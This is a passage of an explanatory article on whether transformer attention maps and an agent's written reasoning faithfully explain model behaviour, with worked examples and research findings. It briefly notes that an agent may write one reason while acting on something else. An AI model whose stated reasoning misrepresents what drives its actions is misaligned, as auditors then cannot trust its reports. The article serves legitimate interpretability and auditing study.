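# Attention weights as explanations, and the auditing of multi-step AI agents

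## Attention weights, agent runs and what counts as an explanation

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, computes numbers called attention weights as it processes text. They show how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of the text when it updates the current piece. Because the weights are easy to extract and to draw as a coloured map over a sentence, researchers and developers often present them as an explanation of what the model did. People who audit AI agents (language models that carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web or running code) usually work instead from a log of the agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote along the way. In both cases, someone must explain behaviour that nobody programmed by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company does not understand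 how its Claude models do most of what they do.

### Tokens, predictions and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for translation from English into German. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such predictions:

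$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. To write text, the system picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the input and repeats. A 300-token answer therefore comes from 300 predictions, and anyone who wants to know why the model wrote something must first decide which of them to explain.

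Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer of the model adds something to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how attention heads add information from other positions in the text, while feed-forward networks work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

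An attention head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines the attention weight, and the value vector is the information that the head copies across. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

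Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a single token $i$, the weight on token $j$ is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps training because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large inputs push the softmax into a region where the model barely learns. The sum runs only up to $i$ because a model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens. The designers enforce this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. A token can still give weight to itself.

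This example uses the three tokens "not", "so" and "good", with made-up numbers. The head is updating "good", whose query is (2, 0, 1, 0). Keys have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k}=2$.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| so | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.90) |
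| good | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.24) |

To get the weights, the model takes the exponentials of 2, 0 and 1, which are about 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each by their sum, 11.11. The last column adds up to the head's result, (0.67, 0.66). The model multiplies this result by one more matrix and adds the product to the vector for "good".

An attention map of this head would show only the weights, and "so" would come last with 9 per cent. But "so" made the largest contribution, because its value vector is ten times as long as the others. Ferrando and colleagues object to using attention weights alone because the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

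A real model has many such heads. The 2017 translation model had six layers that processed the source sentence and six that wrote the translation, with eight heads in each attention block. The writing layers had two blocks each, one for the translation so far and one for the source, so the model had 144 heads in total, each with its own weights. Most current language models keep only the writing layers, but they are larger. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. In such a model, only the last position can access the entire input, so the model has to make its prediction from that position.

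### Attribution and ablation

An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to an output. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats attribution as a form of local explanation, which covers a single prediction on a single input. A global explanation covers how the model works in general. Attention weights are one candidate for an attribution score. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part of the input.

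Ablation is closer to an ordinary experiment. The investigator removes or blanks part of the input, runs the model again and measures the change. If $f_w(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to output $w$ on input $x$, the score for token $i$ is

$$f_w(x)-f_w(x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input without that token. Suppose a model labels the review "not so good" as negative with probability 0.90, and the probability drops to 0.15 without "not" but only to 0.88 without "so". The scores are 0.75 and 0.02. They describe the whole model's output, whereas the weights in the table describe what a single head did on the way there. Investigators can also ablate a component, for instance by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average over other inputs.

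Ablation also has problems. Removing one word at a time treats the words as independent, as Zhao and colleagues note. If a review makes the same complaint twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, so both would score near zero even though the complaint determined the label. A text with missing words may also be unlike anything in the training data, and some models stay highly confident on inputs cut down to nonsense. Ferrando and colleagues add that popular attribution methods often disagree with one another on the same prediction. Attribution scores therefore depend on each method's assumptions, which anyone relying on the scores needs to know.

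### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Their example of plausibility is a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision. The component is trained on justifications that people wrote, so it will learn to write similar ones, but nothing in that training ties its text to what the model computed.

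A spam filter might add up a fixed score for each word and block any message whose total passes a threshold. The list of scores for a blocked message is a faithful explanation, because the filter decides by adding those scores. If "Tuesday" was the word that pushed the total past the threshold, though, the explanation may not be plausible at all. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) observes that the most faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself, which would not be useful to anyone as an explanation.

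An explanation can help people without being faithful, that is, without correctly showing what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a tool that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, but the highlights would still be false as claims about what drove the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

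The difference matters most when someone takes the explanation as the model's reasons and acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. They suggest this may be the worst case, since the judge would have been safer with an explanation that looked wrong.

They also doubt that any explanation of a large model can be perfectly faithful, because a summary loses information and so will differ from the model's computation on some inputs. They want researchers to establish degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Six years later, researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on several kinds of explanation, lists this as an open problem because the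 available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Agents and runs

So far we have discussed explanations of a single output. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang describe agents as language models that use tools in a loop, based on feedback from their environment. They contrast agents with workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of calls in advance. An agent directs its own sequence until it finishes the task or hits a limit, such as a maximum number of turns. An explanation of an agent's run therefore has to cover the steps it took, which an auditor can't know beforehand as they could with a workflow.

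Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop an early and simple form. Their agent answered questions with the help of three Wikipedia commands: one searched for a page and returned its first five sentences, one found the next sentence containing a given string, and one submitted the answer. Between commands the model wrote out its reasoning, which the paper calls a thought. At each step $t$ the agent chose its next action from the context

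$$c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$$

that is, from everything it had observed and done so far. A thought goes into this context like any other action, but it changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no result. It can affect the run only through what the model writes or does afterwards.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, set the two kinds of object side by side. A single prediction is a mapping $y=f(x)$. A run is a sequence

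$$\tau=(s_0,a_0,o_0,s_1,a_1,o_1,\dots,s_T)$$

where $s_t$ is the agent's internal state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, including any tool call, and $o_t$ is the observation that comes back. (Papers often call the run a trajectory.) Success or failure belongs to the sequence as a whole.

An agent might be asked which of two writers was born first. It searches for the first writer ($a_0$), gets a page about a namesake ($o_0$) and records the namesake's birth year in its state ($s_1$). It then correctly looks up the second writer and compares the two years, but submits a wrong answer. The error becomes visible in the last step, even though that step follows logically from the recorded years. Schluntz and Zhang warn that errors of this sort can compound when agents run on their own.

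### What an auditor wants to know

When auditing a single prediction, an auditor mainly wants to know which inputs mattered, for example whether the model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income or their postcode. An attribution score at least has the right form to answer that question.

After a failed run, an auditor also needs to know what failed, at which step, why, and who or what was responsible. Chaduvula and colleagues give typical examples, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, dropped a strategy, carried a false belief forward or did not recover after an error. They also report that attributions could show which general behaviours were associated with success but did not reliably locate the fault in a given failed run. When several agents work together, the auditor has to identify the agent responsible as well as the step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures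 and When?* (2025) sets this task for language models acting as judges.

When an agent's answer is marked wrong, the fault often lies outside the model, in the search tool or the scoring. Yao and colleagues read 50 runs in which their agent's answer had been marked wrong on HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several Wikipedia passages. They attributed 47 per cent to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck in a loop of repeated steps. In 23 per cent, the search had returned nothing useful. In 29 per cent, the agent had the right answer, but the scoring rejected it because it didn't match the expected wording. The sample is small and the model is old.

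Schluntz and Zhang had a similar experience with a coding agent that kept getting file paths wrong after it moved out of its starting directory. They changed the agent's tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. An auditor who looked only for the model's reasons would have missed the problem with the tool.

People first try to answer these questions with what they can see. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that more interpretable models could be a "side benefit" of their design, and they printed attention maps in an appendix. Similarly, Yao and colleagues said that written reasoning lets people inspect the basis of an agent's decisions. Attention and written reasoning came into use mainly because they improved performance, and the explanation was a by-product.

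The attention weight of 0.67 on "not" multiplied a value vector, and an agent's written thought enters the context from which the agent picks its next action. Both take part in the computation, but neither necessarily accounts for the result. The other 143 heads or the feed-forward layers may have determined the prediction, and the agent may have written one reason but acted on something else in its context. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that written reasoning is the model's own report and can differ from what caused the behaviour. Bibal and colleagues trace a dispute, running since 2019, over whether attention maps explain predictions.

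Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" should be treated as a claim that someone still has to verify. The same applies to attention maps and an agent's written reasoning. Both are visible by-products of a computation, and before an auditor uses either as evidence, someone has to show that it reflects the computation that produced the output.

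## Reading an attention map from a transformer

An attention map is a coloured table. Each row belongs to the token that a head is updating, each column to a token that the head can draw on, and the weights in a row add up to 1. A left-to-right model gives no weight to later tokens, so a 1,000-token text produces 500,500 weights per head. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 16,128 heads (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*), so it produces about eight billion weights for that text. A map that fits on a screen shows a tiny selection of them, and its reader has to know which row, layer and heads they come from.

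### Choosing the token, layer and heads

A model predicts each token from the position before it. To explain why a translation system wrote "student" after "a", a reader needs the row for "a", but can easily use the row for "student" by mistake. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that the correct way to read a row also depends on the layer. They trained a system to translate German into English, picked the German word with the largest weight in each row, and compared the resulting word pairs with a reference alignment. In the row for "a", early layers gave most weight to "ein", the German for the input word "a", while later layers gave most weight to "Schüler", the German for the output word "student". In the best layer for each reading, the error rate was 29.8 per cent when they matched rows to the input word and 47.7 per cent when they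 matched them to the output word.

Some displays sum each column to show how much attention each token received. In a left-to-right model, this favours early tokens because more positions can attend to them. Even when each position spreads its weight evenly over the tokens available to it, the first of four tokens receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and the last receives 0.25.

Attention weights in the first layer can track each word's influence on the prediction better than those in the last layer, even though the last layer is closest to the output. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied a small six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets ...". They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the ranking of words by that change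 with their ranking by attention weight. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last.

Heads present a similar problem. If one head in a layer of 32 gives a word a weight of 0.96 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.03 and the word nearly disappears from the map. Showing a single head avoids this, but even the smallest Llama 3.1 model has 1,024 heads, and someone who looks through enough of them will probably find one that highlights the word they expected.

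### Weight and contribution

In the earlier worked example, "so" had the smallest weight but made the largest contribution, and the gap can be much wider. If a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens whose value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5, their contributions have lengths

$$0.9\times 0.1=0.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times 5=0.5$$

The map colours the first token nine times as strongly, but the second contributed more than five times as much.

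Kobayashi and colleagues proposed to measure the product instead of the weight. They write a head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the current vector of token $j$, and $f$ turns that vector into what the head adds to the model. ($W^V$ and $W^O$ are learned matrices and $b^V$ is a learned constant.) Their score for token $j$ is the length $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, and they call the method norm-based analysis.

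Kobayashi and colleagues applied norm-based analysis to BERT, an older Google model that reads a whole text at once instead of generating one. Earlier researchers had noticed that many BERT heads gave huge weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator contributed little, because the heads with large weights on it tended to have short vectors for it (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also had shorter vectors for common words, while the weights showed almost no relation to how common a word was. A map of weights doesn't show these shorter vectors. In the translation system, norm-based analysis cut the best layer's error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent.

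However, norm-based analysis measures only the length of each contribution, not its direction. In the earlier example, "so" added 0.90 to the second number of the head's result and "good" subtracted 0.24 from it, but the analysis would count both as positive contributions. The score also covers only the layer where it was measured. Another head may cancel out a large contribution, or later layers may not use it.

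### Attention sinks

Current generative models also give large weights to tokens that carry little meaning, most often the first token of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its weight must still go to some token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention on average and 83 per cent in one layer.

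The first token draws heavy attention almost regardless of its meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that 99 per cent of heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave it more than 30 per cent of their attention on average when the input was ordinary text, and 91 per cent did so when the input was random tokens. These attention sinks seem to get stronger as models get larger. Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 80 per cent and found that 46 per cent of heads passed it in the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 78 per cent in the largest.

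*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how this happens. A few early feed-forward blocks add some extremely large numbers to the sink token's vector. A normalisation step then makes that vector, and therefore the token's key, nearly the same for every prompt. Heads whose queries match the key give the token a large weight, but its value vector is short. Gu and colleagues compare the sink to a store for spare attention that adds almost nothing to the result.

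A large attention weight on the first token usually means that the head is contributing little, as in one first-layer head of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, this head gives it nearly all its weight. Otherwise, the weight goes to the marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues found that the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head adds little when it attends to the marker. This appears as a dark first column in the head's attention map.

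They argue that models benefit from idle heads because every attention layer blends tokens together, and many layers of blending could make the tokens hard to tell apart. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma with the start marker removed. If their argument is right, models trained on longer texts should also have stronger sinks, and they found this in small models they trained themselves. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) likewise doubts that sinks are necessarily a defect.

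A sink can still be essential to the model. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place. Removing it raised the prediction loss, a measure of error, from 2.69 to 7.56. An auditor who ablated the marker would see a large effect and might conclude that the marker held important information.

If the first column is deleted and the rest rescaled, the map should also give the share of attention that the sink took. Suppose a head's weights are 0.90 on the marker, 0.06 on "not", 0.01 on "so" and 0.03 on "good". The rescaled map shows 60 per cent on "not", although the head gave that word only 6 per cent. The sink is also not always in the first column. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole text. In these models, the sink moves between refinement steps and often falls on blanks. For models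 that take images as well as text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which the sink carries information about the whole input and influences the answer, so deleting it there could remove evidence.

Sinks can also distort averages. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) averaged attention over all layers and heads to measure how it falls with distance. It fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off, but in one Llama model it jumped at a distance of exactly 100 to more than three times its level at a distance of five. Their sampling had lined up that distance with the first token of the text, and they excluded the point.

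### Different weights, same output

Take three tokens whose values are single numbers, 0, 1 and 2. Two quite different sets of weights give the same result:

$$0.25\cdot 0+0.5\cdot 1+0.25\cdot 2=1\qquad\qquad 0.5\cdot 0+0\cdot 1+0.5\cdot 2=1$$

The middle token looks most important in one map and is blank in the other, yet the rest of the model receives the same number, 1, in both cases. Any weights of the form $(0.25+\lambda,\;0.5-2\lambda,\;0.25+\lambda)$, with $\lambda$ between −0.25 and 0.25, also give 1, so the middle token's weight could be anything from 0 to 1.

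Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the general condition. Let the text have $n$ tokens and the value vectors $d_v$ entries. A row of $n$ weights has to satisfy $d_v$ equations to reproduce the head's output and one more to add up to 1. The number of independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the output is therefore at least

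$$n-d_v-1$$

When this difference is positive, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output, and the weights are called non-identifiable. In the example, the difference is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so the difference is positive for inputs of 66 tokens or more, which is a few sentences. The weights can still have little room to change if a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, because the other weights cannot fall below zero. In the example, only (1, 0, 0) gives an output of 0.

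The proof does not show that the particular set of weights the model computed is wrong. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the proof starts from finished weights, whereas a head has to compute them from queries and keys, whose size also matters. But the proof does mean that readers can't assume every feature of a map affected the output. The next section covers experiments that swap in other weights to test how much this matters in practice.

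Brunner and colleagues also propose a correction called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that the value vectors cancel out. Both maps in the example reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. In BERT, the correction removed the peak on the separator in the middle layers. Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they are harder to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights remain a probability distribution.

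### Mixing across layers and attention rollout

The edges of an attention map are labelled with words, but only the first layer works on vectors that stand for single words. In later layers, each position holds a mixture. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each BERT position still came from its own token. The median was 30.6 per cent after the first layer and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. By the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30 per cent of positions. Even so, a simple linear conversion could recover the original word for 93 per cent of positions. A label on a late-layer map is therefore usually right about which word the position started from, but gives little information about what else the position contains.

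Suppose a model reads "not good". In layer 1, the row for "good" has a weight of 0.8 on "not" and 0.2 on itself. In layer 2, these weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The representation of "good" already contains much of "not" by layer 2, so a map of that layer alone makes the negation look less important than it is.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, tries to trace the mixture back to the input words. It averages the weights over the heads in each layer to get a table $W^{(l)}$, and allows for the fact that a layer adds its result to the token's existing vector. It then multiplies the layers together:

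$$A^{(l)}=0.5\,W^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which carries each token forward unchanged, and $L$ is the number of layers. For "good", the adjusted weights on "not" and "good" are (0.4, 0.6) in layer 1 and (0.05, 0.95) in layer 2. The position for "not" contains only "not", because nothing precedes it. The rollout weight of "good" on "not" is

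$$0.05\times 1+0.95\times 0.4=0.43$$

which is more than four times the 0.1 on the map of layer 2.

In the verb experiment, rollout's correlation with the effect of blanking out words reached 0.71 in the last layer, against 0.29 for the raw weights. Abnar and Zuidema found a weaker correlation when they compared rollout with gradients on 100 examples from a sentiment classifier, 0.13 against 0.09 for the raw weights. The verb result may not carry over to ordinary use, because one word plainly decides the answer in that task and the model was small and trained only for it.

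Rollout assumes that a layer's result and the existing vector always count equally, and that attention weights measure contributions. It leaves out value vectors and feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses the method, therefore cautions that its "information flow" is not the exact evolution of the model's internal vectors. Rollout also doesn't use the model's output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout scores are the same whichever class the model favours, so a rollout map cannot separate the words that supported "negative" from those that supported "positive".

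Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models that read in both directions and warned that left-to-right models would bias it towards early tokens. Sinks make this bias much worse. If every position gave 80 per cent of its attention to the first token, the adjusted share would be 40 per cent per layer, and after ten layers all other tokens together would have $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6 per cent. *AtMan* (2023) compared rollout on a generative model with a method that suppresses attention to each part of the input and measures the change in the output. On a question-answering test, where the highlighted text should contain the answer, rollout reached a precision of 23.1 and the suppression method reached 73.7.

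### What sets the weights and what the head copies

An attention map shows the weights that a head's query and key matrices produce, but not what the head copies, which depends on its value and output matrices. Two heads can therefore have identical maps even if one makes a word more likely and the other makes it less likely.

An attention map also doesn't show why the weights fell where they did. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) work through a known case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Alice". Certain late heads copy a name to the output, and their maps would show weight on "Alice". Heads earlier in the model change the late heads' queries so that they avoid the repeated name. When Chen and colleagues traced what fed those queries over 100 prompts, the earlier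 heads typically ranked highest. Someone who looked only at the late heads would see which name they copied but not why they avoided "Bob".

The same work shows that a component can have a large contribution score without mattering for the task. Components in the model's first layer got large scores on every prompt, including control prompts without the repeated name. Chen and colleagues had to compare the two kinds of prompt to tell these components from the ones that mattered for the task.

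Feed-forward networks, often called MLPs, have no attention weights, so attention maps don't show them. Dangal and Shakya cite earlier research that located factual associations in GPT models mainly in these networks. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a map might show a large weight on "France", but the step from France to Paris may have happened in a feed-forward network.

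### Getting hold of the weights

Only someone who can run a model and inspect its internals can see its attention weights. Anyone can do this with models whose developers publish the parameters, such as BERT, GPT-2, Gemma and Llama, and research on attention relies heavily on these models. Norm-based analysis and effective attention also need the value vectors, so a saved attention map is not enough for either method.

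Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the same access also lets a developer compute gradients, with about one line of code and one extra pass through the model. Gradient methods typically follow the whole path from input words to output, whereas attention weights describe one point along it. For a developer who wants to know which words mattered to a prediction, Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to prefer attention.

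A company that serves a closed model through an interface normally returns the text and perhaps some token probabilities, but not the attention weights. An outside auditor can still ablate the input by deleting a sentence from the prompt and comparing the answers. The auditor can also run the same prompt through an open model, but the resulting map shows only the open model's attention. If the auditor asks the closed model which words it attended to, the model generates more text, which the auditor cannot check against the weights.

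## Testing whether an attention map explains a prediction

The best-known tests of attention maps come from a dispute that began in 2019, and they used small recurrent networks instead of transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary with it. The type at the centre of the dispute, the BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so the vector at each word can hold information from the whole text. One attention layer then gives every word a weight, averages the vectors and passes the average to a classifier:

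$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$, $h_t$ is the vector at that word, $\theta$ is a set of learned numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Each text has a single row of weights, so researchers don't have to choose among thousands of heads as they would with a transformer.

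Most of the tasks involved sorting texts into two classes. The model labels sentences from film reviews in SST, and whole reviews in IMDb, as positive or negative. It separates world news from business news in AG News, and posts about baseball from posts about hockey in 20 Newsgroups. The Diabetes and Anemia datasets use hospital discharge notes of about 2,000 words. The model has to recognise diabetes in the first and tell chronic from acute anaemia in the second.

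### Does the model need its attention weights?

An auditor can start by checking whether the attention weights affect the model's performance. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) retrained each classifier with the same fixed weight on every word. They compared the two versions by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct.

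Replacing the learned attention weights with equal weights lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later tests, because attention weights can hardly explain a model's predictions if the model does about as well without learning them. On Diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did improve the predictions somewhat. SST was borderline, with a drop from 0.831 to 0.822.

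The answer also depends on the kind of task. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who found that changing the weights seriously hurt a model's performance when it had to relate two texts, as in translation, but had much less effect when it classified a single text. Most of the 2019 dispute concerned single-text classification, which limits how far its results apply to other tasks.

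### Comparing the map with other attributions

The next check is whether the map ranks words in the same order as other attribution methods. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which come from ablating one word at a time. They used Kendall's tau, which goes through every pair of words and counts whether the two rankings agree on which word comes first:

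$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ is the number in opposite order. Suppose attention ranks four words w, x, y, z and leave-one-out ranks them w, y, x, z. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so $C$ is 5, $D$ is 1, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs, and a tau of 0.1 means they agree on 55 per cent. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50 per cent on average.

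Jain and Wallace also tested a simple averaging model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, so no word's vector contains information about its neighbours. The table gives their average tau for each dataset. Two numbers in an entry are for the two classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging model |
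| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The gap between the two kinds of model suggests that the problem comes from showing each attention weight on a single word. In a BiLSTM, the weight applies to a vector that may draw on the whole text. Later layers of a transformer have the same problem.

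One objection is that a long text contains many unimportant words, whose ranking is mostly noise and lowers tau. Jain and Wallace answer that this noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. In the BiLSTMs, those two methods agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on one dataset. They concede that attention may still agree with the other methods about the few most important words, which tau over the whole text would not show.

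The disagreement among attribution methods that Ferrando and colleagues described raises a more serious objection. Neely and colleagues (2021), whose work Bibal and colleagues summarise, compared attention with several newer methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. They concluded that researchers should not judge an explanation by its agreement with others. A low tau does mean that two rankings can't both be right about which words had the larger effect, but the auditor has to intervene in the model to find out which one is wrong.

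### Removing the items with the largest weights

If a map shows what decided a label, removing the items it highlights should change that label quickly. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this in *Is Attention Interpretable?* on models that sorted questions by topic or predicted the rating in a review. Some of these models attended first to words within a sentence and then to whole sentences, but the experiments changed only the last attention layer. To remove an item, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1 and ran the classifier again.

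They first compared removing the sentence with the largest weight to removing a random one. Removing the top-weighted sentence nearly always changed the predicted probabilities more, and the exceptions were mostly near ties in weight. But the effect was often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. This is probably partly because some texts repeat the same point, as in the earlier example of a review that makes the same complaint twice.

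They then removed items one at a time, from the largest weight down, until the label changed. For comparison, they also removed items in random order and in order of gradient, which here measures how much the model's confidence in its label would change if an item's weight increased slightly.

The following made-up example shows how the orders can differ. A classifier labels a text positive if its weighted total of evidence is above zero. Three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and evidence scores of 0.1, 2 and −1, so the total is

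$$0.5\times 0.1+0.3\times 2+0.2\times(-1)=0.45$$

Removing the first sentence leaves rescaled weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and raises the total to 0.8. The label doesn't change until the second sentence is removed too. The gradient for each weight depends on that sentence's evidence score, so ranking the sentences by gradient puts the second one first. Removing only the second sentence lowers the total to about −0.21 and changes the label.

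In the experiments, the attention order usually needed fewer removals than a random order but often more than the gradient order. Serrano and Smith tested 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the last attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

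Even with the better orders, the label often changed only after a large share of the text was removed. In recurrent models that attended directly to words, the label could stay the same after hundreds of words were removed. Models that mixed only neighbouring words changed their labels much sooner, and models with no mixing changed them sooner still. Without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. As with the averaging models above, attention weights identify important words more reliably when each vector still represents one word.

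Serrano and Smith point out that checking whether the label changes is too coarse a measure for a model that generates text, because almost anything might change the next word. An auditor would have to measure how much the probability of a chosen word changes and decide how large a change counts.

### Shuffling the weights and searching for another map

An auditor can also keep the whole text and change only the map. Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was small for many texts, even when one word originally had a large weight. In one example, the model gave a scathing film review a 1 per cent chance of being positive. The map highlighted the word "waste", but shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.6 percentage points.

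Then they searched for the most different map that would still give the same prediction. In simplified form, they looked for new weights $\tilde\alpha$ that

$$\text{maximise }\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

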